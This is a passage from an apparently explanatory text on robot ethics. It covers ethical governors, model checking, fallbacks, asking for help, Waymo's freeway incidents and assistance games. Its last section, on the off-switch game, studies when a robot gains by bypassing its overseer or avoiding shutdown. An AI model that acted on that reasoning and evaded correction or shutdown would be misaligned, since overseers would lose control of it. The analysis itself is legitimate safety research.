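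As Dennis and Fisher explain, GenEth describes each action by scores for ethical features such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature corresponds to a duty to increase or reduce it. To compare two actions, the program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. The principle it learns is a set of inequalities that divides the possible differences into regions, each of which determines which action is better.

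Suppose a patient refuses her medicine, and the robot can either notify a doctor or accept her decision. In an invented example, ethicists judge two cases:

| Case | Extra harm prevented by notifying | Loss of autonomy | Ethicists' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Notify |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Accept her decision |

"Notify if it prevents at least 2 points of harm" fits both judgments, but so does "at least 3". The two principles disagree about a case with 2 points of harm, so the program needs another judgment to choose between them. With eight features instead of two, many more cases could be left undecided in this way.

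The Andersons and a colleague later connected GenEth to a simulator for Nao robots. The robot used a principle with eight features to choose among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer. It could explain a choice by reporting how the options compared and which part of the principle applied. Someone who disagreed would have to challenge the scores or the ethicists' judgments, neither of which GenEth can justify.

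### Checking every possible run

Model checking can establish whether a program follows a rule in every possible run. To check that something never happens, a model checker starts from the program's initial state and works out every state that could come next. It repeats this for each new state and skips the ones it has already seen. If the forbidden event occurs in any state, the checker reports the path that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding the event, it has proved that the event never happens. This works only if there are finitely many states, or if the checker can sort them into finitely many groups.

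In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied this to Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates each candidate action before the robot chooses one. They replaced the physical arena with a 5-by-5 grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

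The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes one did. In one such case, the second human was about to step into the hole, and the hole lay on the straight line between the human and the robot. Dennis and colleagues therefore checked a weaker rule:

always, if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never afterwards believes that the human has fallen in.

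This held for both humans. A second tool calculated that the first human never fell in, while the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The difference came from the robot's first move, which was always to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal. That left the hole between the robot and the second human. A programmer could learn from this that the robot should choose its first square more carefully, even before anyone is in danger.

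The team also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four actions, each of which might or might not lead to four outcomes: the human falling into the hole, the robot falling in, the human colliding with something, and the robot colliding with something. Each action had 16 possible sets of outcomes, so the four actions had 65,536 combinations. In all of them, the engine chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action.

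This proof gives a stronger guarantee than any number of successful trials could, but it covers only the engine's choices given the simulator's predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine can follow its priorities perfectly while the person falls in. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it cannot avoid a move that will later leave it with only bad options. The team checked a new version of the program, which ranks outcomes, so the proof doesn't cover the weighted-sum version that made the physical e-pucks dither between two rescues.

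Dennis and Fisher describe a similar check on ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft that ranks emergency plans by the ethical principles they would break. Model checking showed that ETHAN chose a plan that broke a principle only when every other option was worse. Here too, the proof assumed that somebody had labelled each plan correctly.

### Governors built in 2026

Researchers published several new governors in 2026, but few have controlled a physical robot. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes a governor that derives permissions from explicit reasons, and illustrates it with a therapy chatbot.

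*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working robot, with nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule is an obligation followed by exceptions. One is roughly: if the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after a minute; unless she did too few repetitions, in which case encourage her; unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her what she wants; unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

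The team ran 750 test cases on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and the software selected the correct obligation every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. But most of the governor ran on a separate computer, and the test program supplied made-up conditions in place of the robot's sensor readings. The results therefore show that the software applies the rules as written, but not that a robot can tell when a patient is in pain. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule, without its time limits, on a real humanoid robot called ARI.

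The rule itself is open to question. De Sanctis and colleagues intend the robot to check for a physical problem only after encouraging the patient, and they leave severe problems to its ordinary programming. The robot might therefore first tell a patient who stops because her knee hurts to keep going, and all 750 tests could still pass with this fault in the rule.

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested contrary-to-duty rules, which apply when another rule has been broken, on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to push a cube across a grid of nine cells without entering the middle one, unless a green sign gave permission. The team used defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one, so permission from the green sign overrides the ban. Another rule requires the arm to keep out of the middle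 cell and, failing that, to leave it.

They compared three planners, each over 400 runs. These are the results for the ban on the middle cell:

| How the planner treated the ban | Reached the goal | Obeyed, judging by the cube's centre | Obeyed, judging by the whole cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 99.8% | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| Added a cost for each violation | 95.8% | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| Rejected any action it predicted would break it | 66.2% | 94.8% | 65.5% |

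The last two columns describe the same runs. The strictest planner looks fairly reliable in one and quite unreliable in the other, depending on whether a corner of the cube entering the middle cell counts as a violation. "Keep out of the middle cell" sounds clear but leaves this open, and a lawmaker would probably never think to specify it.

Most of the strict planner's violations came from mistakes about where the cube was or would end up. When compliance was judged on the whole cube, the planner followed the law in 64.7% of runs. Waldner and colleagues raised this to 88.7% by having the planner treat the cube as slightly larger than it was. With perfect information about the cube's position, the figure was 93%.

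The same mistakes triggered unnecessary repairs. The strict planner derived an obligation to leave the middle cell 129 times, and in 68 of those cases (53%) the cube wasn't there. Similarly, if the medicine robot wrongly believed that it had failed to fetch the medicine, its contrary-to-duty rule would make it stand silently beside the sleeping patient with the medicine in its hand.

The repair rule was useful when the law changed during a run. In 152 of 400 runs in a separate experiment, the cube was already in the middle cell, usually after entering legally, when the team withdrew permission to enter it. The repair rule got the cube out by the next step in 114 of those runs. A robot in that position has already broken the law, and without such a rule it has no instruction about what to do next.

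Rules about one robot can also miss dangers that arise between several. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, simulated four agents crossing a shared space, each heading for its own goal. Their governor changes an agent's proposed action *u*₀ to the action *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*₀‖² + *η*Ψ(*u*),

where Ψ measures how badly *u* breaks the rules and *η* sets how much that matters. Without the governor, agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Rules for each agent on its own barely helped, reducing this to 17.9%. Rules about pairs of agents cut it to 3.1%, and rules for the whole group to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The prohibitions here are really costs, so with a low enough *η* an agent will break a rule to stay closer to its original plan.

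Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, used a small language model to judge written descriptions of a robot arm's tasks. They trained it on everyday examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor calculates a risk score,

*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*V*,

where *p* is the model's probability that the task is unsafe, *m* is the probability of whichever label it thinks likelier, and *V* is the variance of the two probabilities. The arm carries out the task if *R* is below a threshold. The second term raises the score when the model is unsure, but the third partly cancels this, because the variance is greatest when the model is certain.

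The model classified about 73% of the test examples correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable examples, or about a third. Its error on unseen examples grew as training went on, a sign that it was memorising. The team tested the governor only on simulated tasks described in text. When the score is too high, the governor moves the arm into a preset "safe pose", whatever the arm is holding.

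## Acting without an order: defaults, fallbacks and asking for help

The Second Law makes a robot obey orders, but nobody gives an order for most of what a robot does. Winfield's small robots, for example, chose a new action every half second. The First and Third Laws cover some of these choices, because a robot without orders must still prevent harm and protect itself. If nobody is in danger and its battery is full, the Laws let it do anything harmless. Its software still has to return an action at every step, even if that action is to stand still, so engineers have to choose a default action.

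### The branch with no condition

Many robots run on a state machine, which is a list of modes with rules for moving between them. A home-care robot might have four modes: waiting, working, asking and calling for help. It moves from waiting to working when its owner gives an order, and to asking when it finds her on the floor. If no rule for leaving a mode applies, the robot stays in it. This helps it finish what it starts, and a "rescuing" mode would have stopped Winfield's e-puck from dithering between two people. But if the owner has fainted, a robot in asking mode will wait forever for her answer unless somebody programmed a time limit.

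A behaviour tree works differently. The robot goes through a list of branches from the top, many times a second, and takes the first one whose condition holds:

1. If a person is lying on the floor, ask if she is hurt, and call for help if she doesn't answer.
2. If there is an unfinished order, carry it out.
3. If the battery is low, go to the charger.
4. Otherwise, wait beside the living-room door.

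The first three branches follow the order of Asimov's Laws. The fourth has no counterpart in the Laws. It also has no condition, so the tree always returns an action.

That last branch also covers everything the designers failed to foresee. If the kitchen is on fire and no branch mentions fire, the robot waits beside the door. It also waits there if its vision software misses a woman lying behind the sofa. So designers should choose a default that suits the situations nobody listed, as well as the times when nothing is wrong. Standing out of the way is usually reasonable in a living room, but a car travelling at 100 km/h has no equally harmless default.

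ETHAN, the program that ranks emergency plans for unmanned aircraft, relies on a similar division. Dennis and Fisher explain that its designers treated normal operation as ethical by default, assuming that testing or verification had already covered it, so ETHAN reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances. This is sensible for most of what a robot does, since tasks such as answering the front door rarely raise ethical questions. But the robot has to detect when circumstances are exceptional, and the robot that missed the woman behind the sofa would classify the afternoon as normal.

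### Standing goals

Engineers can also give a robot standing goals, in the form of costs, and have a computer work out the policy. The usual model, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the cost of each action, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

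This invented example has three states, and the home-care robot makes one choice an hour. Patrolling means going round the house to check on its owner. Docking has a penalty of 2 because nobody checks on her for that hour.

| State | Action | Cost | State an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | Patrol | 0 | Charged (50%) or low (50%) |
| Charged | Dock | 2 | Charged |
| Low | Patrol | 0 | Low (50%) or flat (50%) |
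| Low | Dock | 2 | Charged |
| Flat | Wait for someone to carry it to the charger | 20 | Charged |

If the robot always patrols, it spends on average two hours charged, two hours low and one hour flat, so it incurs a penalty of 20 every five hours, or 4 an hour. If it always docks, the penalty is 2 an hour. The best policy is to patrol when charged and dock when low, which averages two hours of patrolling for each hour of docking and a penalty of about 0.67 an hour. Nobody had to write the rule to charge when the battery is low, because it follows from the penalties. If they changed, the rule could change too. With a penalty of less than about 3.3 for a flat battery, the robot would do best to patrol until the battery went flat.

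With thousands of states, nobody can compare the policies by hand. The computer instead looks for a value *V*(*s*) for each state *s*, the lowest expected total cost from there onwards:

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)].

Here *c* is the cost of action *a*, *P* is the probability of reaching state *s*′, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count a little less. The computer starts with a guess for every *V*, applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle, and then picks the action that gives the minimum in each state. If the robot can't observe its state directly, engineers use a partially observable version, in which the policy selects actions using the robot's estimate *b* of its state.

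Unlike the tree, this robot always has a reason for what it does between orders. But it patrols all night because the table has no penalty for waking its owner.

### The price of a moral principle

An engineer could add that cost to the table, but then the robot would trade the owner's sleep against everything else. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed keeping moral requirements separate from the task. In their method, the cost function describes only the task. A moral principle *ρ* takes a whole policy *π* and returns 1 if the policy is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The computer then looks for the policy that performs the task best among those with *ρ*(*π*) = 1.

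Because the principle applies to whole policies, it can rule out an action that is harmless now but leads to trouble later. Winfield's consequence engine could not do this. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein wrote principles based on three ethical theories. One forbids certain states outright, as a divine command might. Another gives the robot duties and limits its expected neglect of them. The third requires it to act as a moral exemplar has acted in similar states. The researchers tried the method in driving simulations and in a study with planning and robotics experts.

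They also defined a "price of morality", which is the task performance lost by obeying the principle. In the example of the three-state robot, suppose the owner's family decides that the robot must always have enough charge to deal with an emergency, so the low and flat states are forbidden. Every patrol carries a 50% risk of ending in the low state, so the robot can never patrol. It stays on its charger, ready for an emergency but unable to find one. Its cost rises from 0.67 an hour to 2, which makes the price of morality 1.33 an hour.

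Suppose the family instead accepts a low battery a fifth of the time. The robot can then patrol for half of the hours when it is charged. In an average five hours, it patrols for two, docks for two when already charged, and docks for one when its battery is low. That costs 1.2 an hour, a price of 0.53.

The calculated loss from following each principle helps whoever sets the rules, such as a family or a regulator, compare the two before choosing one. It doesn't determine whether either is worth having, and any mistake in the cost function will distort it. For example, a principle against patrolling at night would appear to cause a large loss here, only because the table counts every missed patrol as a loss and gives no value to a good night's sleep.

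### Backup controllers

The computer works out these policies from a model that may be wrong. A trained network may not contain a model that anyone can inspect. Engineers therefore often pair a complicated controller with a simple backup, and add a monitor that switches control between them. The computer scientist Lui Sha called this arrangement Simplex.

The engineers first write a backup controller simple enough to analyse, such as one that just brakes. They then work out the states from which it can always keep the robot safe. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the robot will still be in one of those states at the next check. If it will, the main controller goes ahead; otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it can still keep the robot safe. The engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, so the main controller can be too opaque to analyse.

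Suppose a robot rolls towards a staircase at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres between checks, so the backup must take over at least 0.35 metres from the top step. The safe-distance formula for cars uses the same reasoning, and both calculations depend on the assumed braking rate. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, it needs 0.6 metres and will fall down the stairs even though the monitor worked as designed.

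The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers makes a broader case for simple rules in The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov*. When a child runs into traffic, there is no time for a cost-benefit analysis, so the robot needs an automatic response. Kuipers adds that this response may be wrong, and that the robot should learn better rules from feedback afterwards. If the robot changes its backup in this way, an earlier proof about the backup no longer holds, so a designer who relied on that proof would have to be careful.

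### The minimal risk condition

The backup for a small robot near a staircase only has to stop the robot, but for a driverless car, where it stops also matters. The engineering society SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a car reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

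The word "minimal" means the car has to compare its options. A car with a failing sensor might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or continue slowly to the next exit. Stopping in the lane takes the least driving, but on a freeway it leaves the passengers in front of fast traffic. Reaching the exit is better if the car's sensors still work well enough to get it there. So the car needs a ranking of places to stop and a way to estimate which of them it can still reach.

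Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had trouble with an earlier step, deciding that a trip should not continue. In May 2026 it filed a recall with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane it could not cross and slow down without stopping. Slowing is a reasonable compromise when a car isn't sure what is ahead, because a sudden stop risks a collision from behind, but a car that only slows will still reach the water.

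Stopping can also be the wrong response. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes emergency zones that driverless cars may not enter during a public safety incident and must leave if they are already inside. A car that stopped inside a zone in response to flashing lights would break this rule and might block a fire engine. The car's fallback therefore has to depend on its location, which it must still know when something has gone wrong.

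### When to ask

A robot that is unsure can often ask someone. Suppose its owner tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. Choosing the right one is worth 10 points and choosing the wrong one −50. Asking is worth −2 overall, because she has to get up and see to the bowl herself. If the robot is right with probability *p*, acting alone is worth

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50.

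This is more than −2 only if *p* is above 0.8, so the robot should act alone only when it is more than 80% sure.

The threshold depends heavily on what happens after the question. If the owner answers from her chair and the robot then finishes the job, asking is worth −2 + 10 = 8 points, and the robot should act alone only when it is about 97% sure. In general, if a right action is worth *r*, a wrong one *w* and asking *q*, the threshold is

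(*q* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the robot is fetching a soda, where a wrong choice loses only 10 points and asking loses 2, it should go ahead whenever it is more than 40% sure. If it used the same threshold for every task, it would ask too often about drinks or too rarely about microwaves.

Sometimes the robot should ask about something other than the order. Dennis and Fisher discuss a home-support robot whose owner smokes. They suggest that it could check that she knows the dangers and, if she does, not interfere again. The robot should ask her this instead of making its own calculation about her lungs, and it has to remember her answer so that it doesn't nag her every evening.

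### Robots That Ask For Help

To apply an 80% threshold, a robot needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, but the confidence scores of language models are unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents a way to use these scores without assuming they are accurate. Its system, KnowNo, gives a language model the owner's instruction and a description of the scene. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score, which works like a probability. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a cutoff. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

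The cutoff comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The developers collect past cases with known right answers and record the score the model gave each right answer. Suppose they have 19 cases and want the right answer to survive the cutoff at least 85% of the time. They set the cutoff at the third-lowest of the 19 scores. If a new case comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. KnowNo drops the right answer only if its score ranks in the lowest three, which has a 3 in 20 chance, or 15%.

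Suppose the cutoff is 0.25. For the microwave instruction, the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30. Both pass, so the robot asks for help. If the scores were 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl would pass and the robot would go ahead. The method works even if a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right. If the model is poor, right answers often get low scores, which lowers the cutoff, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often.

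Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the calculation so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the sets of cases they might have collected. For tasks with several steps, they gave each sequence the score of its lowest-scoring correct step, so that the target applies to the whole task and failures don't add up from step to step.

In simulation, a robot arm followed vague instructions such as moving "a few blocks", or putting one block next to a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind. KnowNo came closer to its target than five other methods. One rival kept adding options until their scores summed to the target. In the most ambiguous scenarios, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than that method for the same success rate. The team then tried two real robots:

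| | Arm sorting toy food | Mobile robot in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Chose a right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Asked for help | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| Completed the task when it never asked | 38% | 51% |

Asking for help made a large difference, and the plans met their targets. But the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the robot's ability to carry it out. The guarantee also depends on a correct description of the scene. If the vision software detects one bowl when there are two, the description the model receives doesn't show the ambiguity.

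The robots also asked for help often. The arm needed it at least once in 92% of its trials. Some of these requests were unavoidable because the team deliberately left out information that only the person had. But someone whose robot asks a question in two of every three tasks may start answering without paying attention, and the guarantee assumes that the answers are right.

A more basic limit is that the target is averaged over all tasks and counts every mistake equally. A robot with a 15% failure rate could make all its mistakes with the microwave and still meet the target. Developers could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but each group of tasks would need its own set of labelled cases. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. The robot would also have to recognise dangerous tasks to apply the stricter target.

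The language models in these 2023 tests are long out of date, but that matters less than usual because the guarantee holds for any model. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two options whatever they contained. The planner still met its 85% target with this model by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the main model.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions and to use the method for other decisions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac gave the model worked explanations of similar past cases before it scored its options. This helped distinguish ambiguous instructions from those the model merely had trouble interpreting, so it asked fewer unnecessary questions. In *Explore until Confident* (2024), Allen Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a robot that has to answer a question about a building,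 such as whether somebody left the stove on. The robot uses it to decide when it has looked around enough to answer. Looking around is often better than asking the owner, who may not know either.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's cars use defaults, fallbacks and human help on public roads, and in 2026 California decided that these measures weren't working well enough on freeways. On November 5, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the department as calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety"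 because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing.

This had happened before. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA in July, describes six cases in April in which the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the cars in the May incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

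A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone needs a different remedy from one that recognises the zone but ranks it below other hazards. The first car keeps driving by default. Neither a fallback nor a question to remote staff will help, because the car doesn't detect anything unusual. The second car has the information it needs but applies the wrong rule. It might, for example, swerve between the cones to avoid a slow vehicle because it ranks that as the safer choice.

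Waymo tried to fix both problems. It recalled all 3,871 cars that could travel on freeways without a driver, and updated their software to recognise construction zones better and rank them higher. It added a fallback that slows a car down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. NHTSA's record shows cars returning to freeways from June 25. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that passengers' freeway rides came back gradually from late July. According to *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV told KQED that the November incidents came after these restrictions and corrections.

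The update also improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Patrol cars hold back traffic on open road too. If the car on Highway 280 didn't think it was near roadworks, the improvement would not have applied. If-then rules usually have this weakness, and a company that fixes one reported incident at a time will probably keep having this problem. The safety engineer Phil Koopman makes a related complaint about the freeway recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, asking why Waymo's earlier quick fixes weren't recalls from the start and how many others the public hasn't heard about.

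Waymo's crash figures are nevertheless very good. Sataua gives the company's results for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with similar human drivers:

| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |

An independent study supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

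These figures are compatible with the ban, because a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. Waymo says the November construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The figures also cover all of Waymo's driving, and the company began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025. A low crash rate across a whole city is weak evidence about rare situations in which the default is wrong, though it is good evidence about ordinary driving.

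Waymo's cars also share a policy, so seven of them may well make the same mistake at the same roadworks. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to do so unless the signs were at fault. Kuipers points out that if robots are exact duplicates, the trust that one earns or loses could extend to them all. That makes the DMV's response to a handful of cars more reasonable than the same response would be to a handful of bad drivers.

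Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the crash figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had the same worry about judging safety by miles driven. Reimer also thinks driverless cars should be "magnitudes safer" than people before their use expands. An 82% reduction in crashes makes them between five and six times as safe, and a 95% reduction makes them twenty times as safe, so whether Waymo's cars are even ten times as safe as people depends on which crashes are counted.

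Waymo's driverless cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company has paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Tests at closures could show that, but more miles without a crash would not. To be 95% confident that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in a hundred, Waymo would need them to handle about 300 varied closures in a row without a failure, all with the same software.

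## Obedience: the words of an order, its meaning and the person's preferences

The Second Law requires obedience but doesn't define it, so a robot that has been given an order may still have to choose what to do. It can carry out the words of the order and still do something nobody wanted. In "Little Lost Robot", the modified robot hides among the others because an irritated engineer told it to go and lose itself.

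### Four readings of one order

Suppose the owner of a home-care robot is in her armchair at five in the afternoon and says, "Get me coffee, quickly." What the robot should do depends on what it is supposed to follow:

| What the robot follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her words | Brings the cold half-cup left over from breakfast, the quickest coffee in the house |
| What she meant | Makes a fresh cup, without hurrying so much that it spills |
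| What she prefers overall | Makes decaf, because she hates lying awake and has lost track of the time |
| What is good for her | Lets her make it herself, because her physiotherapist wants her to walk more |

Each row requires more information than the one above it. The robot can find the cold coffee with only a dictionary and a clock. It must know how people use the word "coffee" to make a fresh cup, and how she sleeps to choose decaf. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) traces the attempt to follow an order's meaning, rather than its words, back to "Do What I Mean", software from about 1970 that corrected programmers' errors by interpreting what they had intended to write.

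She has already heard the physiotherapist's advice and would still rather sit, so what she prefers differs from what is good for her. If the robot brings decaf, it corrects a mistake she would correct herself if she looked at the clock, but if it refuses to bring anything, it overrules her decision, which is what Sorell objects to. Even bringing decaf could be wrong, since she may have a reason to stay up late, and the robot could avoid that risk by asking her.

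Asimov's Laws don't mention preferences. The Second Law requires the robot to obey the order, either as worded or as meant, and the First Law pushes it to protect her health. A robot under the Laws might therefore withhold the coffee for the sake of her hips, but it would have no reason to consider her sleep except as it affects her health.

### Whose orders count

If her daughter has told the robot never to serve coffee after lunch, the robot has two contradictory orders, and the Second Law doesn't rank them.

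It seems better to divide authority by subject than to let the newest order win or rank the daughter first because she pays. The mother would decide what she drinks, the daughter would decide what the robot may buy with her money, and the manufacturer would set its top speed. If the newest order won, the daughter's instruction would lapse whenever her mother gave a conflicting one. Ranking the daughter first would give her control over what another competent adult drinks. Dividing authority by subject resembles Murphy and Woods's proposal that robots respond to people according to their roles. People could still disagree about which subject an order belongs to, for instance if the mother sends the robot out for very expensive coffee.

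A person's authority over a robot also depends on their competence. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car going too fast in snow. The car should let its owner take over, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual control by accident.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, 2026 for the company's own AI models, includes a chain of command. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the code outranks users' preferences and that models must resist attempts by web pages or other outside material to change its rules. A household robot needs something similar, or anyone could command it by leaving a note on the fridge. The draft also requires models to stay within the bounds their operators request and not to expand their goals. A robot built to that standard could make a fresh cup of coffee, but it could hardly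 take on its owner's physiotherapy without being asked.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, proposed a mathematical way to follow preferences. Researchers now often call the model an assistance game. Its two players, a person and a robot, receive the same score, which measures how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have, updates these probabilities as she speaks and acts, and chooses the action with the highest expected score.

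In an example with invented numbers, the robot assigns equal probability to its owner caring mostly about speed and caring mostly about taste. Instant coffee is worth 10 to her if she cares about speed and 2 if she cares about taste. Fresh coffee is worth 4 if she cares about speed and 9 if she cares about taste. Before she speaks, instant coffee has an expected value of 6 and fresh coffee 6.5, so the robot would make fresh coffee.

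She then says "quickly". Suppose she would say this 90% of the time if she cared about speed and 30% if she cared about taste. The probability that she cares about speed rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Instant coffee is now worth 8 and fresh coffee 5.25, so the robot makes instant. Unlike an obedient robot, which would treat "quickly" as a command, this robot uses it as evidence about what she wants.

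Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider what the person would do under every set of preferences she might have. With ten possible actions and five possible sets of preferences, there are 100,000 ways to assign an action to each set, and the number grows exponentially with the number of sets. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person knows her own preferences. They could then solve larger games, in which the person chose actions that taught the robot what she wanted and the robot interpreted them that way.

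Teaching matters because a robot can learn only so much from watching someone who acts as if it weren't there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves such a limit for cases where one action is best under two different goals. Suppose the robot's owner always goes to the kitchen for coffee, but goes to the kitchen or the bathroom equally often for water. If the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely, seeing her enter the kitchen raises the probability of coffee to two-thirds. That observation can't raise it further, however rational she is. If she knows the robot is watching, she can hold up the coffee tin to show that she wants coffee.

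Russell later condensed the approach into three principles, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell wrote his three principles to guide designers, whereas Asimov's Laws are rules for the robot itself to consult. He meant them to replace the usual practice of giving a robot a fixed objective, such as a cost function, which it then treats as complete. The home-care robot patrolled all night because nobody had given it a penalty for waking its owner. A robot built on Russell's principles could treat her shouting at it as evidence that she values her sleep. But the term "human preferences" leaves open whose preferences count, so the principles don't resolve the dispute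 between mother and daughter.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective also has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody has programmed it to protect itself. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very simple assistance game to work out when a robot does better by leaving its off switch alone.

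The robot is considering some action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0:

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
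|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for someone who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for someone who errs 40% of the time | 6 | −4 | 2 |

A person who judges perfectly stops the bad action and allows the good one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to her. If it had replaced the two possibilities with their average, 2, it would have gone ahead. In many planning problems that replacement makes no difference, because the robot will never learn more about the value of its actions, but here it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

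If she errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 40%, that is 2, the same as acting at once. If she errs more often, the robot gets a better expected result by bypassing her. Waiting for someone who decides by coin flip is worth 6 − 5 = 1, and her decision is no more useful to the robot than a random event.

The calculation also depends on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 0.5, waiting beats acting by

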